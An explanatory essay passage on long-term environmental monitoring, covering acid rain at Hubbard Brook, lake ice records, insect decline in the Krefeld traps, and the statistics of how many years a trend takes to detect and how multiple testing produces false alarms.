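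Some recent work tries to avoid the bottleneck of identification. In *Linking LC-HRMS Features to Aquatic Toxicity*, Chasse (2025) interviewed Viktoriia Turkina of the University of Amsterdam about a method that assigns signals to toxicity categories directly from their fragments and their behaviour on the column. A laboratory could use this method to decide which unknowns to pursue first, though it would still need to identify a chemical to trace its source. Better separation also helps because it gives cleaner fragments for more signals, but LCGC International (2026) notes that more signals can take longer to process.

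### Keeping the signals for later

The instrument records signals that nobody has yet identified, so chemists can search old files when another chemical comes under suspicion. NORMAN runs its Digital Sample Freezing Platform for this purpose. It also set up MassBank, an open library of fragment spectra, in 2011. By 2018, according to *Emerging pollutants in the EU*, the library covered more than 1,000 environmental contaminants.

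A file is much cheaper to keep than a frozen fish, but it contains only what the original method captured, whereas a chemist can re-extract a frozen sample by a different method. Saving the full shape of each peak in the file takes about ten times as much space as saving only its top, but if a laboratory saves only the top, nobody can recover the shape later.

European researchers have begun to use these archives to advise regulators. In *Beyond target chemicals*, Dulio, Alygizakis and colleagues extended NORMAN's scheme for ranking pollutants to include approximate concentrations from suspect and non-target screening, to support the European Union's chemicals strategy. This work and the German specimen bank's plan for non-target screening make Martin's judgement slightly out of date, but neither amounts to the worldwide search he wanted. Laboratories still lack a common procedure, and Hollender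 and colleagues think the methods are too varied and are changing too fast to set one.

Even after chemists identify a substance, regulators need much more information. In May 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency published a screening value for short-term exposure to 6PPD-quinone, which states may use to protect fresh water. The agency had too few data to set full water-quality criteria, and many of the published studies had not followed standard test methods (EPA 2024). British Columbia set a short-term guideline of 0.01 micrograms per litre by dividing a lethal concentration for coho by four, but there were too few studies of long exposure to set a long-term guideline.

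## Slow change, baselines and long-term research sites

Coho salmon died in streams soon after heavy rain, so people knew something was wrong decades before chemists identified 6PPD-quinone as the cause. A gradual decline is harder to notice. If a population shrinks by 0.5% a year, ordinary variation hides the change from one year to the next, but after a century 39% of the population has gone.

### When Lake Mendota freezes

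Since 1855, people in Madison, Wisconsin, have recorded when Lake Mendota freezes and thaws. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) gives most of the credit to companies that cut and sold the ice. Climate scientists now use these dates, although the companies were not studying the climate.

The lake's ice season has become much shorter. The Nelson Institute's *Winter on Thin Ice* gives an average of 114 days of ice in the 1800s and 82 days since 2000. *Seeing Climate Change in Water*, a summary of a talk by the lake scientist John Magnuson, puts the long-run loss at 19 days a century, or about a fifth of a day each year. Freezing dates can differ by far more than that from one winter to another. The lake froze on 20 January in the winter of 2006–07 and 19 days earlier, on 1 January, in the winter of 2025–26. Anyone who had only those two dates would conclude that it was freezing earlier.

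A short record can also give a misleading rate. Between 1975 and 2005, lakes in southern Wisconsin lost about nine days of ice a decade, nearly five times the long-run rate. Some of that acceleration is real, because the air warmed faster after 1975, but a 30-year record that began with a few cold winters would exaggerate it. When researchers analysed freezing dates, even 50-year records were too short to detect climate change, although longer ones showed it.

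### The invisible present and the shifting baseline

Magnuson called this problem "the invisible present". According to the subtitle of *Long-term ecological research and the invisible present* (Magnuson, 1990), people miss a process because it happens slowly or because its effects come years after their cause. A delayed effect can mislead even someone who notices it, because a recent event will look like the obvious explanation. Magnuson warned that without long-term research people can make serious mistakes in managing the environment. He illustrated this with a series of graphs that reveal more and more of the same record, changing its apparent meaning (Baker, 2003, *Good Read*).

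Distance creates a similar problem. The LTER Network's *Long-Term Ecological Research and the Invisible Present* (2008) lists Magnuson's article beside one on "the invisible place", by Frederick Swanson and Richard Sparks. People who see a change locally tend to assume it is only local, as Indian ornithologists did when vultures disappeared from their sites.

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a kind of forgetting he called "shifting baselines". He later wrote in the journal Solutions that each generation judges changes against the world as it first knew it and commonly ignores earlier generations' baselines. Suppose a fish stock falls by 30% during each of three biologists' successive careers. Each sees a 30% loss, but over the three careers the stock falls by $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%.

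Magnuson's problem arises when nobody has measured for long enough, while Pauly's can arise even when the old figures exist, if nobody looks at them. Shanklin avoided Pauly's problem partly by luck, because he had a backlog of old ozone readings.

### A forest's chemical accounts

Hubbard Brook is a forested valley in the White Mountains of New Hampshire, where the US Forest Service has run a research station since 1955. In 1963 Gene Likens, Herbert Bormann and two colleagues began measuring the chemicals entering and leaving the valley. Likens told The World (2016) that they wanted to use stream water as a doctor uses blood and urine, to check whether something had changed in the forest. The valley suited this because its rock and vegetation were uniform and little water leaked through the streambed, so they could measure almost everything that flowed out.

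Their method resembles bookkeeping. For a nutrient such as calcium,

$$\Delta S = P + W - Q - U$$

Here $\Delta S$ is the change in the soil's available supply, $P$ is what rain and snow bring in, $W$ is what weathering rock releases, $Q$ is what the stream carries away, and $U$ is what the trees take up and keep. The team collected rain because it needed to know $P$. It had specific questions, but none was about acid rain.

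The first sample, from July 1963, had a pH of 3.7. Each one-unit drop in pH means a tenfold increase in acidity. The World reports that the sample was about 100 times as acidic as the team expected, which implies an expected pH of about 5.7. Scientists now put the pH of unpolluted rain at about 5.2, which makes the sample $10^{5.2-3.7}$, or about 32, times as acidic as unpolluted rain. Rain and snow over the whole of 1964–65 had an average pH of 4.2, ten times as acidic as unpolluted rain. The often-repeated figure of 100 therefore seems to come from one unusually acidic sample and too high an estimate of normal pH.

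Nobody could check that estimate against older readings from the valley, because acid rain had begun in eastern North America in the 1950s, before the record there started. Even one of the world's best-known long-term sites therefore has no measurements of the original baseline, and researchers have had to estimate it, partly from rain in remote places.

Likens told CBS News' *What happened to acid rain?* that at first his team did not know where the acid came from or how long the rain had been that way. He got the first clue when he set up collectors around the Finger Lakes in New York State and found similar acidity there. The team published its account of acid rain in 1972. Researchers later traced air masses back to sources of sulphur dioxide, mostly from burning coal and oil, hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. The claim for Hubbard Brook is limited to the discovery of acid rain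 in North America, because the Swedish scientist Svante Odén had described the acidification of rain in 1968.

### What took 18 years

The team's first sample was plainly acid, but Likens has often said that they needed 18 years of measurements to detect a trend. He told the Cary Institute, an ecological research centre in New York State, that it took that long "to state statistically that rain and snow were less acid" than at the start. The time needed depends on how large a trend is compared with the scatter from year to year.

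Sulphur dioxide emissions began falling in about 1970, mainly because of federal regulation. The team published its paper in 1972, so its discovery cannot explain the start of the decline. By about 1981 the record could show that rain was responding to lower emissions. Tracking that response is valuable, but it is targeted work on a known pollutant.

The discovery of acid rain probably had more influence on later law. Likens and other scientists briefed Congress on it, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2024) calls the briefing instrumental in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which came 27 years after the first sample.

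Rain at Hubbard Brook averaged pH 5.1 in 2016–17, according to Driscoll and Fakharaei, who edited the site's own history of its acid rain research. The rise from 4.2 means the rain contained about 87% less acid. It is now close to the estimated natural level.

### The missing calcium

The soil has not recovered in the same way. Acid pushes calcium off the surfaces of soil particles, where roots can reach it, and water washes it into the stream. The rock at Hubbard Brook weathers slowly and replaces little of what is lost. Driscoll and Fakharaei cite a 1996 estimate that more than half of the soil's available calcium had gone. Soil with less calcium neutralises less acid, so the same rain does more damage than it would have done in 1950.

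The researchers also found that the forest had stopped growing. To test whether calcium loss was responsible, they dropped pellets of wollastonite, a calcium mineral, from a helicopter over an entire small watershed in 1999. The dose was meant to replace the calcium that acid rain had removed over a century. The mineral's strontium had a distinctive isotope ratio, so they could trace the added calcium into soil and plants. They compared the results with an untreated watershed nearby.

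The treatment reversed the decline of red spruce and sugar maple. This result is much better evidence of cause than the long record alone, in which acid rain, warming and the age of the forest changed at once. But the researchers learned from the record which nutrient to add and roughly how much.

Elsewhere in the north-east, red spruce is recovering, helped by milder winters as well as cleaner rain, but sugar maple apparently is not. The pH of an untreated stream at Hubbard Brook has been rising by 0.008 a year, about half as fast as the pH of the rain. At that rate, it would take 12 or 13 years to rise by 0.1. Sulphur that built up in the soil is still washing out, and the soil may still be losing calcium. Computer models suggest that full recovery will take decades or centuries.

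In an earlier experiment at Hubbard Brook, researchers removed the trees from part of the forest, and nitrate losses to the stream rose to 40–50 times their previous level. Essays published by the Asahi Glass Foundation, which gave Likens and Bormann an environmental prize in 2003, report that the stream took nearly ten years to return to normal. A study funded by a three-year grant would have recorded the increase but ended before the stream recovered. Hubbard Brook also has an archive of nearly 30,000 weekly water samples dating back to the mid-1960s, according to the U.S. Forest Service, and researchers have recently used some of them to study isotopes in rain.

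### Where ecological surprises come from

Lindenmayer, Likens and colleagues (2010), in *Improved probability of detection of ecological “surprises”*, asked how ecologists could find more of the unexpected. They define a surprise as a result outside both what researchers thought likely and what they had considered and thought unlikely. Their evidence is two surprises from each of four research programmes:

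| Programme | Surprises |
|---|---|
| Hubbard Brook | Very acid rain; a forest that had stopped growing |
| Yukon, Canada | Squirrels that eat newborn hares; a tenfold rise in hares when researchers both added food and kept out mammal predators |
| Victoria, Australia | Marsupials that each use up to 20 den trees; very large carbon stores in old forest |
| Northern California | Patchy, variable digging by gophers; large swings in which plants are common |

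The surprises came from several sources. The Yukon team saw the tenfold rise in hares only because it ran an experiment that changed food and predators together. Changing either one alone had a much weaker effect. The team in Victoria found the carbon stores by combining studies of animals' den trees and of vegetation. At Hubbard Brook, separate studies of stream chemistry and of trees revealed the effect of acid rain on forest growth. Lindenmayer and colleagues conclude that long studies, good questions, time spent outdoors and several kinds of research in one place improve the odds of such discoveries. They also want funders to leave some room for research driven by curiosity.

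This advice comes from experience, but the study was not designed to test it. Its authors lead all four programmes, each of which had run for more than 25 years. The study does not compare them with short studies, long studies that found nothing surprising, or surveys that started without a question. A graph in the paper shows surprises becoming more common after seven to ten years, but according to its caption, the plot is hypothetical and based on the authors' experience. The most famous surprise from these programmes came from the first rain sample that one of them collected, in its first summer.

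Only the two Hubbard Brook surprises were environmental hazards. The others changed what ecologists thought about hares, gophers and old trees, which matters to science but is not the same as detecting harm. The cases do show that researchers with definite questions can still notice something outside them, as Jensen did with PCBs. Likens draws a stronger lesson, that monitoring should start from a question.

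### Networks in the United States and Britain

Data from a single site cannot show whether a change is local or widespread. The US National Science Foundation set up the Long-Term Ecological Research (LTER) network in 1980. The network now has more than two dozen sites, including Hubbard Brook and the Wisconsin lakes. Researchers at each site pursue their own questions and contribute data to comparisons between sites.

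In the mid-1990s the network brought together researchers who held ice records from different countries, and they built a shared database that now covers 865 lakes and rivers. Only 66 of these have more than a century of data. One of the oldest records is from Lake Suwa in Japan, where priests at a Shinto shrine have noted the ice since 1443. *Seeing Climate Change in Water* reports that ice cover there shrank by about a day a century until the early 1800s and by 19 days a century afterwards, the same rate as at Lake Mendota. Building or drainage in Madison could not explain a matching change in Japan.

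Britain's Environmental Change Network, which dates from 1992, is closer to open-ended monitoring. Its sites all use the same methods to record weather, soil, water, plants and animals. One site, Rothamsted, is an agricultural research station with crop samples going back to 1843. Scientists have compared radioactivity in its old and recent samples, a use that nobody could have planned when the collection began.

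### Why long records run out of money

Schlesinger, in *Long-term Study*, compares reading an environmental trend to watching the tide. Watching two waves isn't enough to tell whether the water is rising; that takes 10 or 15 minutes. He complains that funding agencies prefer the immediate discoveries typical of medicine and engineering. A tenth year of monitoring rarely produces such a discovery, even though later measurements are useless without it.

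The benefits also go mostly to people who did not pay. Suppose a record will be worth £10 million to society in 18 years, and the agency that funds it will receive 5% of that benefit. If the agency discounts the future at 4% a year, the record is worth

$$\frac{0.05 \times £10\text{ million}}{1.04^{18}} \approx £250{,}000$$

to the agency today. In this invented example, waiting halves the value, but sharing the benefit divides it by 20. An agency could therefore take a long view and still refuse to pay.

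The legal scholar Eric Biber adds a political explanation in *The Problem of Environmental Monitoring* (2011). He observes that nobody holds rallies in Washington for more monitoring, while critics can easily portray it as waste. Some agencies also have reasons to avoid the results. An agency that exists to produce timber may not want good wildlife counts, because they could create pressure to log less. More funding does not guarantee useful data, either. Programmes in the Chesapeake Bay spent millions on monitoring, yet critics could rightly complain that the data did not show whether the clean-up was working.

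Biber favours separate monitoring agencies, which would have no logging or building targets to protect. But a separate agency may coordinate less well with the managers who need its data, and it might have few allies when budgets are tight.

The carbon dioxide record at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, is the best-known example of these troubles. Charles David Keeling began it in 1958, and budget cuts interrupted it for a few months in 1964. Such gaps are permanent because no one can go back and sample the air. In his 1998 memoir, *Rewards and Penalties of Monitoring the Earth*, Keeling described repeated struggles with agencies that considered the work routine monitoring and so no longer worth a research grant. The record became the standard evidence that carbon dioxide is accumulating in the air.

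In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's 2026 budget by more than half. The US weather and ocean agency, NOAA, proposed closing its climate laboratories, including the one that runs the Mauna Loa observatory. Congress rejected most of these cuts in January 2026. The LTER Network has published a strategic plan for 2026–2035, but according to its website, the foundation has supported it through a series of much shorter grants. The last two completed grants ran for four and five years, and the current one began in August 2024.

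## How many years a trend takes to show, and how many alarms are false

Likens and his colleagues needed 18 years of samples to show that the rain at Hubbard Brook was becoming less acidic. A statistician can estimate the wait in advance from the size of the trend, the ordinary variation around it and how closely each reading resembles the one before.

The trend is the steady change in the readings, usually given in per cent a year. Noise is all other variation, from sources such as weather, differences between animals and laboratory error. If the noise is 4%, about two-thirds of the readings fall within 4% of the trend line. Noise often comes in runs, because a warm month tends to follow another warm month, and a few high months in a row can look like the start of a rise. Autocorrelation, written $\phi$, measures how closely one month's noise resembles the next. It is 0 when one month's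 noise does not help predict the next month's, and near 1 when the two are almost the same.

Anyone testing for a trend can make two mistakes. The first is a false alarm, which means seeing a trend in pure noise. By convention, scientists usually accept a 5% chance of this. The second is missing a real trend. Statistical power is the probability that a monitoring design will detect a real change of a given size, so a design with 80% power misses one such change in five.

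### The formula

Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for the years of monthly data needed for 90% power at the 5% level. If $\sigma$ is the noise and $\omega$ the yearly trend, then

$$n \approx \left[3.3 \times \frac{\sigma}{\omega} \times \sqrt{\frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}}\,\right]^{2/3}$$

The 3.3 comes from the team's test, in which a trend counts as detected when the estimate is more than twice its standard error (the typical size of the error in the estimate). A true trend of exactly two standard errors would pass only about half the time, because estimates scatter on both sides of the truth. To pass 90% of the time, the true trend has to be 1.28 standard errors larger, and $2 + 1.28 \approx 3.3$.

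The two-thirds power comes from the way the standard error shrinks as the record grows:

$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sigma}{n^{3/2}}\sqrt{\frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}}$$

A longer record has more readings to average, which contributes a factor of $n^{1/2}$. Its first and last readings are also further apart in time, so the trend produces a larger difference between them, which contributes a further factor of $n$. Setting the trend equal to 3.3 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives the formula.

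With 4% noise, the formula gives these waits, in years:

| Trend per year | $\phi = 0$ | $\phi = 0.2$ | $\phi = 0.5$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 26 | 30 | 37 |
| 0.5% | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| 1% | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 3% | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The top row gives the ozone loss scientists expected from CFCs, and the bottom row is close to the rate at which spring ozone fell at Halley. A trend 30 times weaker takes about ten times as long to detect, since $30^{2/3} \approx 9.7$.

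Planners rarely know $\phi$ well at the start. For ozone at Tateno in Japan, Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that a trend of 0.3% a year would take about 14 years to detect. Estimating $\phi$ from only two years of data would give a plausible range of 9 to 20 years.

The wait also depends on the site. A 5% per decade change in ground-level ozone would take about 12 years to detect at Cape Grim in Tasmania and 56 in Samoa, where the readings are much noisier.

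### Why more samples help less than expected

An agency might sample more often to detect a trend sooner. If every reading were independent of the others, the wait would be inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of readings a year. Twice as many readings would shorten the wait by 21%, and eight times as many would halve it.

Autocorrelation reduces the gain from more frequent readings, because readings taken closer together resemble each other more. The 30-year wait in the table is for $\phi = 0.2$ from month to month. If the resemblance fades steadily with time, weekly readings shorten that wait only to about 28 years, and continuous measurement does hardly any better.

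Analysing more animals each year runs into a similar limit. If $\sigma_y$ is the variation between years, $\sigma_f$ the variation between fish in one year and $k$ the number of fish, the noise in the yearly average is

$$\sqrt{\sigma_y^2 + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{k}}$$

Sampling more fish reduces only the second term. If years vary by 10% and fish by 20%, cutting the catch from 20 fish to 12 raises the noise from 11.0% to 11.5%, which adds about half a year to a 15-year wait. *Part D. Programme for monitoring of contaminants and their effects*, a manual for the countries around the Baltic, allows this cut for herring because fish caught in the same year differ little. The programme made this cut in 1996 at Landsort, on Sweden's Baltic coast, according to *Trend detection with non-detects in long-term monitoring, a mixed model approach*.

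*Incorporating uncertainty in Indigenous sea Country monitoring with Bayesian statistics* reports that, in a survey of fish off the Kimberley coast of Australia with five years of data, using up to four times as many video stations at a site would not have improved statistical power.

Reducing the noise at its source is often a better use of money. Swedish collectors take herring of similar age and size at the same time of year. They also avoid guillemots' late-season replacement eggs, which tend to contain more pollutants. Analysts can also remove some noise afterwards. Stockholm University's *Plankton measurements reveal the Baltic Sea's contaminant levels* describes a study of PAHs, pollutants found in soot and oil. By adjusting for the most relevant outside factors, the researchers cut several years from the time needed to detect a trend in almost every series.

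### A new instrument halfway through

Long records usually outlast the instruments that produce them. When a new instrument reads higher or lower than the old one by an unknown amount, the analyst has to estimate the jump as well as the trend, and the two are easy to confuse. Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that such a jump halfway through the record increases the time needed to detect a trend by more than 50%. At a typical American station measuring ultraviolet light, a trend of 1% a year would take about 19 years to detect instead of 12.

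Ignoring a sudden shift in the data can produce a misleading trend. Total ozone at Huancayo in Peru seemed to be falling by about 1.1 Dobson units a year, but the trend almost disappeared when researchers allowed for a sudden, unexplained drop of 11 units in November 1982.

Running both instruments side by side, as Shanklin did for a fortnight at Halley, can remove most of the penalty. Laboratories can do the same by analysing shared samples. The Swedish marine programme moved its PFAS analyses to another university in 2020, and *Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) within the Swedish Monitoring Programme* (Soerensen and Faxneld, 2023) reports that the two laboratories' results differed little. But the laboratories calculate their limits of quantification differently, which could disturb short-term trends for substances with concentrations near those limits.

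### What ten years of Swedish samples can show

In *Temporal and spatial trends of PCBs, DDTs, HCHs, and HCB*, Nyberg, Faxneld and colleagues calculated the smallest trend that the same programme could detect with 80% power from ten years of samples. In guillemot eggs, whose high and stable fat content keeps the noise low, it was between 6.2% and 11% a year, depending on the chemical. For a collection of Arctic series, they quote 11.9–20.5%.

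These are large changes. A pollutant whose concentration falls by 6.2% a year loses almost half of it in a decade. At 13% a year the loss is three-quarters, and the weaker Arctic series could easily fail to detect a decline that steep.

The most abundant PCB in the Swedish samples fell by 2–9% a year where the trend was significant, so ten years of data would often be too few to detect the decline. Over the full records, several of which began around 1980 or earlier, the programme had close to 100% power to detect a change of 10% a year in everything except eelpout. In the latest ten years, only a few series showed a significant fall in that PCB. A steady decline of 3% or 4% a year would produce the same result, so the lack of significant trends is poor evidence that the decline had stopped.

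*Spatio-temporal trends of PCBs in the Swedish freshwater environment 1981–2012* found that one PCB fell by 4.4–7.2% a year in Arctic char from two lakes but showed no trend in perch from two others. The perch series had relatively low statistical power, so it may have missed a decline in those lakes too.

A monitoring programme can make its statistical power look better by aiming to detect only larger changes. Sépaq, which runs Quebec's national parks, usually aims to detect changes of 2% a year. *Optimization of an ecological integrity monitoring program for protected areas* describes 5% as more realistic and finds that most indicators need at least 20 years. However, raising the target does not make the programme detect a given trend any sooner. An indicator that declines by 5% a year has lost 64% of its value after 20 years.

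### How long it takes to see an animal population change

White (2019), in *Minimum Time Required to Detect Population Trends*, used real counts to estimate how many years of monitoring it takes to detect a trend. For 822 vertebrate populations with at least 35 years of data, he cut each record into every possible shorter run of consecutive years and checked how often runs of a given length showed a significant trend. He took the shortest length at which 80% of runs did so as the number of years needed.

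Detecting a trend took 15.9 years on average. It took at least ten years for about 72% of the populations and at least 20 for 31%. Fish typically needed more than 20. Lifespan and generation time made little difference once White accounted for the strength of the trend and the variability of the counts, although he had expected long-lived animals to need longer records.

That casts doubt on fixed rules such as the one used by the Red List of threatened species, which can class an animal as vulnerable after a 30% decline over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. White found that this period is too short for a reliable result in some populations and longer than necessary in others. Counting for too long can delay decisions. He cites a study of Pacific gray whales in which 11 years of counts would have been enough to assess their recovery, eight years before the United States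 took them off its endangered list.

White's average is only a rough guide, since 747 of the 822 populations were birds and none were insects. He also found that populations with more autocorrelation needed fewer years, the opposite of what Weatherhead's formula implies. Weatherhead's $\phi$ measures autocorrelation in the noise left after removing the trend, while White's measure applies to the counts themselves, and a strong trend makes each count resemble the last. White also used ordinary regression, in which a run of autocorrelated noise can look like a trend.

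When a population rises and falls, a short record can show a significant trend in the wrong direction. As White describes his method, it counted any significant slope as a detection, even one of these. White and Bahlai's *Experimenting with the past to improve environmental monitoring programs* describes the test more strictly, as agreement with the trend in the full record. It also cites a long farm trial of ploughing methods, in which more than a third of runs shorter than ten years gave a significant but misleading answer about which method was better. Short records can therefore produce false confidence as well as missed trends. However, a study of bird surveys cited in the same paper found that short or infrequent sampling was enough to tell whether a species was increasing or declining, though not by how much.

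### A thousand series and fifty false alarms

The calculations so far each concern one series, but open-ended monitoring involves many. Ammar, Sköld and colleagues report that the Swedish marine programme has 36 series of animal samples, which chemists analyse for more than 100 contaminants. In 2023 Norway's coastal programme covered more than 180 contaminants and biological effects in five species, according to Miljødirektoratet's *Contaminants in coastal waters 2023*.

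Suppose that an agency follows 1,000 series, of which 10 are really changing. It tests each at the 5% level with 80% power. The expected numbers of alarms are

$$10 \times 0.80 = 8 \text{ true} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 990 \times 0.05 \approx 50 \text{ false}$$

Only about one alarm in seven is real, even though every test worked as designed. In practice, the false alarms would probably cluster, because related chemicals measured in the same fish share the same noise.

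Nyberg and colleagues tested every series at the 5% level. They found many declines and, over the latest ten years, a few rises, including two PCBs in cod from one site and the fungicide HCB in perch from two others. Some of these rises may be real, but with this many tests, a few would be expected by chance. The two PCBs were measured in the same cod, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

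Some false alarms come on top of the 5%. White and Bahlai warn that biologists can see a false decline if they start monitoring a bird where it is abundant. Numbers at an unusually good site are likely to drop back towards normal even if the species as a whole is stable. *Trend estimation for complex survey designs of water chemistry indicators*, about lakes in California's Sierra Nevada, found that some statistical methods raise false alarms more often than their stated rate.

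The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Nyberg's team compared the chemical make-up of samples from four periods, which gave six pairs to test, so it required a level of $0.05/6 \approx 0.0083$. With 1,000 tests, the level is 0.00005, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%.

An estimate then has to be 4.06 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, to count as a change. If the agency has collected only enough data for 80% power at the old threshold, its power drops to about 10%. The agency avoids nearly all 50 false alarms but finds one of the ten real changes instead of eight.

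To recover the power, the agency has to wait. For 90% power, the wait grows by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{4.06 + 1.28}{1.96 + 1.28}\right)^{2/3} \approx 1.39$$

or about 40%, which turns 10 years into 14 and 30 years into more than 41. This is a moderate price for watching a thousand things instead of one, and it rises slowly. A million series would lengthen the original wait by about 63%. But four more years can matter a great deal to a population that is halving every year, as Pakistan's vultures were.

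### A cheap alarm and a closer look

An agency can avoid much of that delay by treating the first alarm as a reason to investigate rather than as a finding. In a two-stage design, it keeps the loose 5% test for all 1,000 series, then runs a focused study of each one that triggers an alarm.

Suppose the focused study has 90% power and a 1% false alarm rate. It confirms about 7 of the 8 true alarms and, on average, half of one of the 50 false ones. The agency runs about 58 focused studies instead of 1,000, and most of the changes it reports are real. It still misses nearly three of the ten real changes, because both tests have to detect a change before the agency reports it ($0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$).

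The best first threshold depends on how much time and money each follow-up check takes. If the agency loosened the first test to 20%, it would catch about nine of the ten real changes at that stage, but would also have to check about 200 false alarms. That is reasonable if each check takes an afternoon with a second instrument, but not if it requires an expedition.

The second stage needs new evidence from another site, another method, an experiment or stored samples. Retesting the same series would only reproduce any fluke in it. The vulture researchers got such evidence without planning to, when road counts showed a collapse and a separate study of carcasses found the drug.

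Stored samples are especially useful because the formula uses years of data, which can include years before measurement began. The Swedish programme began measuring PFAS in 2004 and 2005. Soerensen and Faxneld report that chemists then analysed stored herring going back to 1980 and guillemot eggs to 1973, so the programme had a record of about 30 years almost at once.

A faulty follow-up check can delay a true alarm, as the South Pole station's mistaken ozone readings delayed NASA's. Investigators who treat one negative check as final may miss a real discovery altogether.

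### An effect no one has specified

Every power calculation starts with a trend of a stated size in a stated quantity. An agency can estimate the noise and the autocorrelation from its own records, but the formula also requires the trend size, $\omega$, which has to come from a hypothesis.

The agency can calculate the smallest trend it could detect in each of its data series, as Nyberg's team did. It then knows which trends in herring or guillemot eggs it would probably miss. It still cannot calculate its chance of detecting an unforeseen hazard, because that also depends on whether the hazard would affect anything the agency measures, and nobody has a basis for estimating that probability.

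Even the choice of monitoring site depends on how large an effect is expected at each one. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that a rise in ultraviolet light of 5% a decade would take about 16 years to detect in Tucson and 20 in Detroit. But judging by past ozone losses, they expected a larger rise further north, and the rises they expected would take 30 years to detect in Tucson and 26 in Detroit.

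The season also affects how long a trend takes to detect. Suppose a quantity declines by 3% a year in one month and does not change in the other eleven. The trend in the annual average is only 0.25% a year, which takes about 16 years to detect with 4% noise and $\phi = 0.2$. With the same noise, someone who knew which month to examine would need about six years, even with a single reading a year. The British group at Halley had this problem when it set aside its spring data as too variable.

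## What the Krefeld insect traps can and cannot show

Estimates of how long it takes to detect a trend usually assume that someone keeps measuring the same thing at the same places. But the best-known evidence of insect decline comes from a German society that moved its traps from one nature reserve to another. Its members were sampling to assess the insects in each reserve and build an archive of specimens, not to measure a trend.

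### A society that kept its catch

The Entomological Society Krefeld, founded in 1905, is a largely volunteer group in western Germany. Since 1985 its members have used Malaise traps, tents of fine netting that are black below and white on top. Insects fly into the netting, climb towards the light and fall into a bottle of alcohol. Vogel (2017) reports in the Science article *Where have all the insects gone?* that the society makes its own traps because commercial ones vary in ways that affect the catch.

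The society kept all the samples, and its members weighed the insects wet instead of drying them so that they could identify the species later. They poured each catch onto a sieve, waited until ten seconds passed between drops of alcohol, and weighed it. Repeated weighings of the same samples differed from their average by only about 0.4%.

In 2013 the Krefeld Entomological Society returned to two spots in the Orbroicher Bruch, a reserve in Krefeld where it had trapped insects in 1989. Sorg, Schwan and colleagues (2013), in *Ermittlung der Biomassen flugaktiver Insekten im Naturschutzgebiet Orbroicher Bruch*, report that the two traps caught 1,117 and 1,426 grams in 1989 but 257 and 294 grams in 2013. Every week's catch was lighter than in the same week of 1989, apart from two weeks when a fault spoiled one of the 1989 catches. They wrote that weights alone were not enough to identify the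 cause.

Two years of trapping are not enough to establish a trend. If the 1989 catch had been twice as large as in a normal year, the underlying loss would have been 54–59% instead of 77–79%. But in 2014 the society trapped again at 19 of its earlier sites, which gave it new evidence from other places.

Tumbrinck presented the data to a committee of the German parliament in January 2016 (*Ursachen und Auswirkungen des Biodiversitätsverlustes bei Insekten*), before they appeared in an international journal. Ecologists at Radboud University in the Netherlands then analysed the weights with the society's members. Some of these ecologists had earlier linked declines in insect-eating birds to insecticides.

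### The analysis of 63 sites

Hallmann, Sorg and colleagues (2017), in *More than 75 percent decline over 27 years in total flying insect*, used 1,503 catches, weighing 53.5 kilograms in total, from 63 sites between 1989 and 2016. Traps ran at 37 of the sites in only one year, at 20 in two years, and at the other six in three or four.

Each bottle had collected insects for about 11 days on average, so the team treated its weight as the sum of daily catches. In simplified form, the expected catch $z$ on one day in year $k$ at site $s$ is

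$$\log z = c + rk + \text{season} + \text{habitat} + u_s$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $r$ is the yearly trend, and $u_s$ accounts for some sites being richer in insects than others. The estimate of $r$ was −0.063, a fall of 6.1% a year. At that rate, about 18% ($e^{-0.063 \times 27}$) of the midsummer catch would remain after 27 years. Losses were smaller in spring and autumn, so the decline over the whole season was 76.7%.

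To try to explain the decline, the team estimated the weather at each trap from 169 weather stations, used aerial photographs to measure land use within 200 metres, and used lists of the plants growing within 50 metres. These data helped to explain why some catches were heavier than others, but not why catches had declined. The average temperature had risen by 0.5°C, which should have increased the catch. Together, the measured changes would have left insect biomass stable or raised it by about 8%.

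Hallmann and colleagues had no data on pesticides, fertiliser or how farmers worked the land. They considered more intensive farming a plausible cause because farmland surrounded 94% of the sites. This is partly an argument by elimination, which would also apply to any other cause they had not measured.

### How well the decline stands up

The obvious objection is that most sites appear only once. If the society had happened to trap in rich places first and poor ones later, the catch would have fallen without any loss of insects. Hallmann and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the 26 sites sampled in more than one year, and found a decline of 76.2%. (They explain that trapping a reserve year after year might deplete its insects, although Sorg told Vogel that a trap catches only about as much per day as a shrew eats.)

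That check rules out much of the problem with sites but less of the problem with years. The society made 29 of its 33 return visits between 2013 and 2016, so a few poor summers could have lowered most of the later readings. Because the model has a term for each site but none for each year, it treats every catch from a bad summer as separate evidence of decline, although all of them share the same weather. The published range of 74.8–78.5% is therefore probably too narrow. *Insect Decline—A Forensic Issue?* lists this kind of error, called temporal pseudoreplication, among the criticisms of insect studies.

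Later catches make it less likely that a run of bad summers explains the decline. Mühlethaler, Köthe and colleagues (2024), in *No recovery in the biomass of flying insects over the last decade*, put the same type of trap in 21 reserves across Germany in 2020 and 2021. Their catches were about as low as the society's had been in 2007–2016. The team chose reserves next to farmland and needed the landowners' consent, so these were not a random sample of German reserves either.

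The early years could still have been unusually good for insects. The society trapped at eight sites in 1989 and then at no more than four a year until 2013. Its catches peaked in 1994, so the decline does not depend on the first year alone, but a good spell in the early 1990s would exaggerate it. Older evidence suggests that insects had declined before the 1990s. In 1964 the ornithologist Theo Schreurs estimated that the Orbroicher Bruch had less than 20% of the large insects it had in 1936.

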